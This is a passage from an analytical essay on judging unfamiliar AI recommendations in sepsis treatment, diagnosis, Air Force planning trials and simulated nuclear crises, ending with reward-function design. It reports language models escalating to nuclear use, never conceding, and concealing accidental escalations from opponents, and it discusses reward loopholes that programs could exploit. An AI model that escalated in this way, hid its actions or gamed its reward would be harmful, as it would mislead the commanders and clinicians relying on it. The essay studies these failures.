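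Nori, Daswani and colleagues described an earlier version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The system begins with a short summary of the patient. A second program holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system requests it. A language model chooses each step by playing a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another proposes tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then asks a question, orders tests, or gives a final diagnosis if it is confident enough.

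A good test gives different results for different diseases on the list. Suppose an infection and a cancer are equally likely. A blood test that is positive in 90 per cent of cases of either disease leaves the chances at 50–50. If a biopsy is positive in 95 per cent of the cancers and 5 per cent of the infections, a positive result raises the chance of cancer to 95 per cent. MAI-DxO makes this kind of comparison through its language model's reasoning rather than a formula.

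Researchers can judge an AI system's unfamiliar line of questioning by whether it leads to the correct diagnosis, and they can compare the system with doctors on hundreds of cases. A doctor can also check a strange diagnosis more easily than a strange dose, because another test can often confirm the diagnosis, while no test can show whether a patient who died would have lived if given less fluid.

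The results still come from simulated cases. Journals publish difficult cases that somebody eventually solved, whereas many real patients have vague symptoms that pass without a diagnosis. In the 2025 version, the program holding the file made up plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. A generalist working alone is also a weak comparison on such cases, since a hospital would normally call in specialists. These limits matter for how much the system would help in a hospital, but they do not explain away a lead of 47 percentage points. Even after correctly diagnosing septic shock, a doctor must decide how much fluid to give.

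### What would settle the sepsis question

Answering the dosing question requires a randomised trial of the program itself. Hospitals would randomly assign patients to usual care or to care in which doctors see the program's recommendations, then compare deaths after 90 days. Random assignment spreads differences between patients evenly across the groups, including those that no record contains.

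A third group would make the result much more informative. Its doctors would follow a simple rule that gave about the same average doses as the program but did not adjust them to each patient as the program does. If the program did better than usual care but no better than the simple rule, hospitals could adopt the rule, which everyone can understand. If the program did better than both, that would show that its individual recommendations were useful, even where nobody could explain them.

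A trial already under way may help test OVISS's preference for early vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a comparison of two hospital guidelines, one that recommends adding vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and one that recommends it at 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants, with the main data due by July 2026 and the study ending in December 2027. A clear benefit from the lower threshold would support starting vasopressin early, but it would not show that OVISS can choose the right hour for each patient.

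Trials of the programs themselves would have to be larger. A two-group trial needs nearly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40 to 35 per cent, and about 9,300 in each if the fall is only to 38 per cent. Doctors would also have to follow enough of the program's unusual advice for the trial to test it. If they rejected most of the unusual doses, the two groups would receive nearly the same treatment, and a finding of no difference would not establish whether those doses help.

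## Battle plans and simulated nuclear crises: how AI has performed

No army can run a randomised trial of a campaign plan, so the evidence on military AI comes from exercises and simulations. In US Air Force comparisons on short tactical problems, the best planning software outperformed human planners. Researchers have also had language models play national leaders in invented crises. In the best-known of these studies, the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945.

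### The Air Force planning trials

The Air Force calls its trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Developers work for about two weeks beside the officers who would use their programs. In DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, six companies and one military team wrote programs to choose the best available weapon against an already identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the programs responded in under ten seconds, offered 30 times as many options as people working alone, and were about as accurate. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

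Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the trials, gave somewhat different numbers in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced ten options in eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. He added that some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, a program might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

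Neither account gives the overall share of unworkable plans. The closest figure comes from the department, which estimated that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not, and an officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need 100 hours to find them all. The software saves time only if it ranks its options well enough for officers to ignore most of them.

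DASH-3, held that September, set a harder task. American, Canadian and British personnel had to draft complete courses of action, for instance to plan an air strike, move aircraft away from a damaged base or protect a disabled navy ship adrift. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The programs took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable.

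Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that led the trials, explained much of this gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and programs received the same 20 or so pages of background, but people forgot or misremembered details under stress. The company behind the best program had also reworked the spreadsheets and text beforehand so its software could read them. Ohlund said none of the programs was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

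The published comparison is also uneven because it compares the best program with people in general, leaving out the weaker programs and the best human team. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff manually added events such as airfield closures. DASH-3 is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake General Claude described. Still, a lead of 49 percentage points is large, and the conditions that hurt the human planners (unfamiliar problems, too much to read and too little time) are common in war. The Air Force has continued the series. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes an event at which competing companies' programs ran inside government-owned software, but reports no new figures on plan quality.

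### What "viable" measures

The Air Force counted a plan as good if it was "viable and tactically valid". The official accounts do not list the criteria, but Ohlund says the programs had to consider risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. By these standards, a plan that leaves a bomber without enough fuel to get home is bad whoever wrote it, but a plan that breaks a tactical rule for a good reason could also be marked down.

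The 97 per cent score therefore shows that the best program planned quickly and competently by standards officers already accept. DASH gives commanders a reason to use software for ordinary advice when they are short of time. But because the plans were judged and not fought out, the score isn't evidence that the program found anything officers would have missed, or that its plans would have beaten an enemy. To test originality, the organisers would have to record how often human teams proposed each plan, then play out the rare ones against skilled opponents. If the rare plans won more often than the common ones, commanders would have some reason to take strange advice seriously.

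### How a course-of-action generator works

The companies in DASH have not published their designs, but *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how such a program could work. The design follows the steps of a human staff. A language model first reads the orders from higher headquarters and extracts the task, its purpose, the constraints and any further tasks the orders imply. For example, an order to take a hill so that other troops can pass implies that the road beside it must also be made safe.

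Other programs map the enemy's positions. They start from the enemy's doctrine, which might place command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills, and fit this pattern to the real terrain. They then correct the map using reports from drones and scouts. The map shows sighted units in solid lines and units whose positions are only inferred in dashed lines. The software uses this map to predict what the enemy is most likely to do.

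The generator then combines the available troops, routes and weapons into many possible plans and runs each one in a simulated battle against the enemy's most likely action. It compares the plans on their chance of success, expected losses and reliability, and recommends one to the commander, with reasons. Park and colleagues propose this design but do not test it as a whole.

The simulated battle is the step most likely to produce a strange plan that fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time if the enemy stays on a ridge and 55 per cent if he counter-attacks. A march around the ridge succeeds 85 per cent of the time if he stays and 10 per cent if he counter-attacks. If the enemy has a 55 per cent chance of staying, a generator that tests plans only against his most likely action will rank the march higher. Counting both possibilities, however,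 the march succeeds about 51 per cent of the time and the direct attack about 58. The march is better only if the enemy's chance of staying is above about 64 per cent.

The design also tends to favour ordinary plans. Park and colleagues suggest training the simulation on past battles, doctrine and plans that officers have chosen as the best in tactical discussions. A simulation trained this way may undervalue a good plan that those officers would never have chosen. Whether a generator produces unfamiliar plans, and whether those plans are any good, therefore depends as much on the simulation as on the program that drafts them.

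### Early simulations of crisis decisions

Whoever plans an air strike is given an aim, but a crisis adviser has to weigh competing aims, such as holding territory and avoiding nuclear war. Researchers have tested how language models do this by having them run countries in simulated crises.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues started this line of research with a war game among eight invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they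 shifted when the researchers changed details of the scenario. All of these models are now several generations old.

In an October 2025 paper arguing for meaningful human deliberation, Drinkall also measured whether models keep to the laws of war. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air war among six unnamed nations, with the same model playing all six. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to bombing hospitals and refugee camps. Llama 3.1 struck a purely civilian target in 66.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7 per cent. The models averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 such strikes per simulation, respectively.

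Each simulation involved 252 choices, so even Llama's civilian strikes made up only about 1.4 per cent of them. But a commander who carried out those strikes would be ordering attacks that the law forbids. Drinkall also assigned each civilian or dual-use target a typical death toll based on past attacks, such as 10 for a power station and 210 for a hospital. The average toll for the strikes that the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, a rise that a test of only one or two turns would have missed. The results also depend on the list of actions, since a planning tool that did not offer hospitals as targets could not have selected one. No human players were given the same list.

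### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study of AI in nuclear crises. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons, while State Beta had a much larger army and a leader with a reputation for unpredictability.

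In every turn a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same moment, so neither could wait to see what the other did. The models chose from 30 options on a scale of escalation. They saw only descriptions in words, but Payne used a number for each option to work out the results:

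| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic restraint |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, from one on a military target to several |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
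| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war |

An action at 125 or above also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally moving up by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's instructions prompted the models to consider disclosing them, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

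Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. In about 650 choices, no model selected any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. Of 285 explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, we will do that", 77 led the other side to take a milder action on the next turn.

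The 95 per cent figure may include games without a nuclear strike, because Payne counts any action at 450 or above as tactical use, including the threats at 850 and 950. An appendix mentions three occasions when a side threatened strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three separate games with no later strike, the share of games with a nuclear strike would be 17 in 21, or 81 per cent, which is still very high. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents raised its lesser choices of 725 and 950.

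### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games could run for 40 turns, and the other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six out of eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline, which means moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900 with one, which falls between the scale's two threats to destroy cities.

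In one deadline game about a government's survival, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a record of restraint. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it chose several nuclear strikes, which it described as limited to military targets, and an accident turned them into a full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted another conventional attack.

With only twelve games, a split in wins at least as lopsided as none in four and six in eight would occur about 6 per cent of the time even if deadlines made no difference. The change in behaviour is better established than the change in results, because GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. But Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The deadline games had their own stories, including an imminent attack and the overthrow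 of the government, which may have caused part of the change.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 is cautious because human raters rewarded harmless answers during its training, but admits that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Such training would make the model reluctant to act aggressively, though the prospect of certain defeat can overcome that reluctance. An officer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a time limit would have thought it far more restrained than it later proved.

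### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring rules gave the models a strong reason to escalate. After each turn, territory moved to the side that had taken the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a side that made a concession while its opponent attacked would lose territory. A side that gained five points won at once. Nuclear strikes reduced both sides' forces, but the score did not include dead civilians, ruined cities or the anger of allies.

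One of Claude's games against itself shows how much a side could gain from a threat. By turn 5, one side was down by 3.95 points and close to defeat. On turn 7 it threatened to destroy the enemy's cities (850) while its opponent made a lesser nuclear threat (350), and it won the game outright. Under the rules, a threat against cities counted for no more than the lesser threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a nuclear strike could make later threats more valuable.

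The stories, like the scores, gave a player who took them seriously few reasons to compromise. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive, and hesitation meant annihilation. In another, there were good reasons for the taboo on nuclear weapons, but every option had to be considered. In a third, allies would desert a leader who backed down.

### Newer models and different questions

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models in August 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models chose from a short list of options, with no designated correct answer. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22 per cent. The models almost always answered no when asked whether a country without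 nuclear weapons should build them.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, ran nearly the opposite experiment. A model advised a nuclear power on the last turn of a game against an enemy that could not retaliate. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when its side was already winning comfortably. The same model therefore looks restrained or ruthless depending on the test:

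| Test | What the rules rewarded | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing, as no answer was correct | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Going further than the opponent | Reached 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with little time to recover | Reached 450 or higher in every game |
| Touchent | A nuclear launch | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

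These percentages measure slightly different things. Payne counts games, and the two sides together made about 31 decisions in an average game. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include one. For 95 per cent of games to include one, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent. Counting by games therefore explains only part of the difference between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues.

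Models in the benchmark also often changed their advice when asked the same question again. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A commander who saw only one of these answers would not know that the next might have been the opposite. Consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

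### Whether the behaviour is alien

Unlike AlphaZero's sacrifices or a sepsis program's odd doses, these choices came with explanations that any student of the Cold War would recognise. The models wrote about credibility, windows of opportunity and escalation control. Gemini even defended its own unpredictability as a way to frighten opponents, an idea that the American strategist Thomas Schelling made famous. These explanations are easy to understand, though they may not be the real causes of the models' choices.

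Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that this is to be expected. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats, resolve and deterrence much more than how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only if others believe it, while their private doubts rarely reach a model's training data. A model trained on these texts could sound like a strategist but escalate more readily than officials who read the same books.

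Panda and Reddie also think it is a mistake to treat games between models as war games, because war games are meant to study how people judge a situation under pressure, and a game without people provides no evidence about that. They would rather use language models to write scenarios, suggest an enemy's likely responses and analyse what human players said afterwards. They are right that Payne's results don't show how people would judge a crisis. But this objection matters less for a commander whose adviser is a language model, because that commander needs to know how the model behaves. Panda and Reddie also present Payne's hypothesis about training as an explanation of why models escalate, when Payne uses it to explain GPT-5.2's restraint.

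Payne had already answered part of the criticism in the paper. All three models received the same descriptions of the two states, yet behaved very differently. In the scenario that warned of an imminent attack, Gemini chose full nuclear war by turn 4. Claude noted that the intelligence was uncertain, began by returning its forces to their starting positions and later won. The text and the rules therefore did not determine every choice. But this does not explain what the models had in common, above all their refusal to concede anything, which the scoring could well have produced.

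Touchent's experiment offers better evidence that human writing shapes the models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones, though the rules were identical. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language the model had to reason in. It launched 93 per cent of the time when explicitly told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The language should make no difference to a program that only calculates the winning move. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but could not inspect the training data. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so the reward seems to have mattered more for them. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a study of simpler conflict games, likewise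 attributes agents' behaviour to both their training data and their instructions.

The strongest evidence that the models behave unlike humans is that they made no concessions. Real leaders make concessions, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders then. But Khrushchev risked a real war, and people playing a game know that nobody will die. Payne also notes that the historical record covers only about 80 years and contains no nuclear war between great powers, so nobody knows how people would behave under still greater pressure.

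### A test that would separate the explanations

Most of this uncertainty exists because no people played Payne's game. Lamparth's study compared models with experts, but it used older models and had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues, who had no human answers either, recommend collecting experts' responses to their scenarios. To provide a comparison for Payne's game, officers and diplomats would have to play it under the same rules, with the same stories, deadlines and accidents. If they also used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, the models would be responding to this unusual game much as people do. About two dozen games with people and as many with models would usually be enough to detect a difference between nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and in 60 per cent.

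The researchers should also change the scoring while keeping the stories the same. In one version, territory would still go to the side that escalated further. In another, nuclear use would lower both sides' scores so much that each would do better by compromising. If people and models both stopped escalating in the second version, the original scoring was probably the main cause of the escalation.

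Researchers could test for imitation by keeping the scoring and removing the language of nuclear war. "Threaten the enemy's cities" would become a move with a neutral name and the same effect on the game. A model that was imitating Cold War writing rather than following the payoffs would then play differently, as Claude did when it reasoned in Japanese. If models still refused every concession under neutral names and scoring that rewarded compromise, while people in the same games made concessions, there would be good reason to call the behaviour non-human.

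## Who decides what the machine should trade for what

A system's recommendation may seem strange to an officer or doctor because the system calculated better than they did, or because it made an ordinary calculation with different priorities. Those priorities come from the reward function, the score that the system learned to maximise. Someone has to write that function, and a person who would have written a different one may find the resulting plan inspired or insane.

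### Winning, and winning by a lot

AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, so it gave away points for safety when it was ahead. Go players took many of these moves for mistakes. *SAI* (2019) reports a test in which two strong amateurs looked for wasteful moves in 20 wins by Leela Zero, which also plays only to win, and 20 by SAI, a related program set to aim for a high score. Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found no wasteful moves in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's. Leela Zero still won more games overall, so the moves that looked weak did not harm its goal of winning.

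Rewarding the margin alone would be worse, as *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains, because a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of a narrow one. Suppose one move wins by half a point 95 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average margin of 0.45. Another wins by 40 points 30 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by ten, for an average of 5. A program that maximises the margin picks the second move and loses 70 per cent of the time.

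A score that counts only victory also doesn't reward a losing program for limiting its losses. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's play collapsed in its fourth game against Lee Sedol once it had no clear path to a win. It made threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost it points or future chances. A general who could no longer win would try to save the army, but AlphaGo's score was the same whether it lost by one point or fifty.

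### Soldiers, civilians and the objective

A military score has to put several kinds of loss on one scale. Reporting on the Army War College conference, Breaking Defense asked exactly how many American soldiers' deaths an officer would accept to save 100 civilians, since software that optimises a score needs a number. Suppose a planning program uses this one:

Score = 1000 × chance of success − own deaths − k × civilian deaths

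Here k is the number of soldiers' deaths that count as much as one civilian death. If k is 2, the program will accept up to 200 soldiers' deaths to save 100 civilians, other things being equal. It compares two plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Own deaths | 20 | 50 |
| Civilian deaths | 40 | 10 |
| Score if k = 1 | 840 | 740 |
| Score if k = 5 | 680 | 700 |

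The scores are equal when 880 − 40k = 750 − 10k, which gives k = 4.33. The program recommends Plan A when k is lower than that and Plan B when it is higher. If the software's designers set k at 5, an officer who would have set it at 1 receives a plan that is less likely to work and kills 30 more of the officer's own soldiers. The officer may mistake the effect of this difference in k for a blunder or a stroke of genius.

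The 1,000 points for success matter as much as k, so answering the War College question would not settle the choice. Plan B loses 30 more soldiers and saves 30 civilians, so an officer who values their lives equally might expect a near tie. Plan A wins by 100 points because ten percentage points of success count as much as 100 lives in the score. If success earned 300 points instead of 1,000, the ranking would flip at k = 2. An officer could think hard about how to weigh soldiers against civilians and still get the wrong plan because nobody had discussed the weight on success.

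The officer can often find out why she and the program disagree by asking for the forecasts behind both plans. If she accepts the figures in the table but would still choose the other plan, their priorities differ, and the program's record of accurate forecasts is no reason for her to give way. If she doubts that Plan B would kill only ten civilians, they disagree about facts, and that record matters a great deal. She can check this only if the program reports each part of its score separately.

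### Longer life or better life

Doctors face the same problem when a treatment that saves more lives leaves the survivors worse off. Suppose 60 per cent of patients survive treatment X, with a quality of life of 0.5 on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health. Only 50 per cent survive treatment Y, but their quality of life is 0.8. A program that maximises survival recommends X. One that maximises quality-adjusted life, which multiplies time alive by its quality, recommends Y:

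X: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

Y: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

If survivors of either treatment live for ten years, X yields three quality-adjusted years per patient and Y yields four. But ten more patients in every 100 die under Y, which may shock a doctor trained to save lives. X yields more than Y only if its survivors rate their lives above 0.67, where 1 is full health. People who live with a disability often rate life with it higher than healthy people who imagine it, so the machine's recommendation can depend on which group its designers asked.

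Designers also decide which deaths count. The AI Clinician's reward counted deaths up to 90 days. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, count only deaths before the patient leaves intensive care, because a program penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. Their concern is reasonable, but a program with this shorter horizon receives the full reward for a patient who goes home and dies the next week.

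### The weights in OVISS

OVISS, the program that times the second drug in septic shock, shows how such choices look in a serious medical study. Kalimouttou and colleagues combined death with four short-term measurements. The Bottom Line lists the points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient survives another hour | +1 |
| Lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, falls over six hours | +1 |
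| Low blood pressure rises to at least 65 within four hours | +1 |
| Organ-failure score improves over six hours | +3 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over four hours | +1 |
| Patient dies | −20 |

Seven improvements in the organ-failure score therefore outweigh a death. According to The Bottom Line, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours gets 24 hourly points, the same as one who dies after 44 hours (44 − 20). The study also discounted each later hour by 1 per cent. With that discount, the patient who died has a slightly higher score, about 22.8 points to 21.4, if the other measurements are ignored.

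No doctor holds these priorities, and the designers did not intend them. They needed frequent rewards because a program has difficulty learning which hour's decision mattered from a single result at the end of a stay. OVISS also controls only the start of one drug, so it cannot earn hourly points by keeping a patient on the ward. But The Bottom Line is right that the weights seem to come from neither clinical necessity nor patients' preferences. The data lacked long-term results such as survivors' mental and physical abilities, so the score could not have distinguished treatment X from treatment Y.

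The study's own check suggests that the weights matter, because the link with mortality lost statistical significance under equal weights. According to The Bottom Line, the team equalised only the components other than death. If so, the result depended on counting organ failure three times as heavily as blood pressure. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, holds that if small changes in the weights produce a very different policy, researchers have found a problem in how they defined the goal rather than the best treatment. A loss of significance is weaker evidence of such a problem, since the estimate may have become less certain while the advice stayed much the same. It is still a good reason for a doctor to ask how often the recommended hour changes with the weights.

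### Goals that reward the wrong thing

A program can also earn a high score in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. If the convoy program's designers had rewarded only avoiding losses, its best policy would have been to keep the convoy at its depot. In Zhao's medical examples, rewarding short hospital stays can encourage doctors' software to recommend discharge too early, and a reward based on whether patients take their medicine ignores whether the medicine helps them.

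Xu and colleagues discuss a reward of one point whenever average blood pressure lies between 70 and 80. A program can collect it by giving enough vasopressor to hold the pressure there, whatever the drug does to the rest of the body. They propose rewarding changes in the patient's condition instead:

Reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) − λ × cost of treatment

Φ is a score for the patient's overall health, γ is the discount on the future, and λ sets how heavily the harm of treatment counts. Ignoring the discount and the harm, the program earns 0.3 points once when a patient's health score rises from 0.4 to 0.7. It earns nothing more while the score stays at 0.7, and it loses the 0.3 if the score falls back to 0.4. The program can no longer gain points by holding a patient steady, or by making a patient worse to earn points for the recovery.

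This removes one loophole, but somebody still has to choose λ and decide what belongs in Φ. Xu and colleagues had a language model write many versions of the scoring code, asked doctors to check the measurements it used, and used statistical tests to choose among the versions. The resulting programs did better than doctors in estimates from old records, but such estimates have the weaknesses that undermined the AI Clinician's results. Zhao warns that fluent software can hide a disagreement about values without resolving it, and wants developers to be able to trace each term in a score back to a person who asked for it.

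Some of what doctors want is missing from both the score and the data. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, note that hospitals cannot electronically record all the ways a patient loses fluid. The AI Clinician might therefore recommend more fluid for a patient who any doctor can see already has too much. The doctor has information that the program lacks, which is a better reason to refuse the advice than the advice being unusual.

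### Prohibitions and attitudes to risk

Designers can give unacceptable acts a large penalty, but the program will still recommend such an act if the expected gain is larger. Suppose the military program loses 500 points for bombing a hospital. If the strike raises the chance of success from 30 to 90 per cent, the program gains 600 points and recommends it. If the program estimates only a 10 per cent chance that the building is still a hospital, the expected penalty falls to 50 points. Zhao therefore argues that developers should not rely only on large negative rewards to represent absolute medical exclusions, such as a drug that a patient must never receive. A hard constraint removes the forbidden plans before the program scores the rest.

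Numerical limits can work the same way. If the program must choose the plan most likely to succeed among those with no more than 15 expected civilian deaths, it chooses Plan B. Below the limit, civilian deaths no longer count. The program would choose a plan with 14 expected civilian deaths over one with none if the first were one percentage point more likely to succeed. A limit on the average also permits gambles, because a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths has the same average as ten certain deaths. Zhao notes that limits on averages may not be enough where a rare failure would be severe, and that doctors may need the power to block individual actions.

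Whether a program takes such gambles depends on how much its score rewards each outcome. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how KataGo's designers tried to make it win by more without becoming reckless. The program scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a bonus that grew with the margin but flattened out. At the initial setting on a full-size board, the first ten points of a lead added about 0.15, and the points from 60 to 70 added only about 0.01. KataGo therefore gained by extending a small lead but had little to gain from gambling for a crushing victory.

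Deaths may call for a curve that bends the other way, because losing 100 soldiers from a unit of 120 destroys it, which can be far more than ten times as bad as losing ten. The military score above counts every death equally, so it misses this difference. Scharre found that game-playing agents as a group are neither bolder nor more cautious than people, and that they switch between extremes depending on what their goal rewards. OpenAI Five, for instance, attacked constantly and was good at judging when a badly wounded character could still risk fighting. So a commander who has seen a system play safe in one exercise can't assume it will do so under a different score.

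### Showing the options instead of one answer

Designers can avoid fixing the weights in advance by having the program present several options. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition of the Pareto set, which contains every policy that no other dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Plans A and B belong to the set because A is better on success and own deaths and B is better on civilian deaths. A Plan C with a 75 per cent chance of success, 60 own deaths and 45 civilian deaths is worse than both on every count, so the program can discard it regardless of anyone's priorities.

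Showing the whole set can also reveal compromises that a single score hides. Suppose Plan D has an 85 per cent chance of success, with 40 own deaths and 30 civilian deaths. Neither A nor B dominates it, but it beats B only when k is below 3 and beats A only when k is above 7, so no value of k puts it first. A commander who could accept neither 50 dead soldiers nor 40 dead civilians would still choose it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that some human preferences do not fit any score that adds up its parts. It adds that preferences change over time, and that a program that has already learned a range of policies can adjust without new training. This would help if a government revised its aims during a war.

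Kalimouttou and colleagues estimate that OVISS did better than doctors on each of five measures, namely mortality, blood pressure, organ failure, drug dose and lactate. If those estimates are right, OVISS dominates ordinary practice on these measures, and a doctor could prefer it whatever weight she gave each one. She would need the weights only to choose among several such improvements. But all five estimates come from the same records, and better care by alert teams could inflate every one of them.

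Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, tested programs that learn a range of policies from intensive care records, balancing survival against the use of resources such as days in hospital. The user chooses the balance when asking for advice. This makes the trade-off visible but leaves open who should choose. A hospital manager short of beds and a patient's daughter would choose differently, and a doctor who shifted the balance towards shorter stays would owe the family an explanation.

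### Fitting the patient's values

Patients disagree about which treatment is best, so a program that ranks treatments by a single score imposes one answer on all of them. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made this objection to IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how long patients lived without the disease. A patient and her doctor could discuss her wishes after seeing the list, but by then the software had already ranked one treatment as best. McDougall wanted "value-flexible" programs in which each patient's priorities shape the ranking from the start.

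Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that the program only advises, supplying evidence that the doctor and patient then use to choose together. Di Nucci adds that doctors pressed their own priorities on patients long before computers did, and that software able to handle large amounts of data may be better than an overworked oncologist at taking individual wishes into account. Di Nucci's most interesting worry is that adding a patient's values to the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, answers that she sees opportunities as well as risks for shared decisions.

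Di Nucci's distinction works for a program that reports each treatment's survival rate and side effects, but not for one that ranks the treatments, because putting X above Y already depends on a judgment about how much quality of life matters. The fear of opacity is easier to address, because a program can show the medical forecasts first and then let the patient see how the order changes with her priorities. In the earlier example, she would need to consider only whether life after X would be worth more or less than 0.67 to her.

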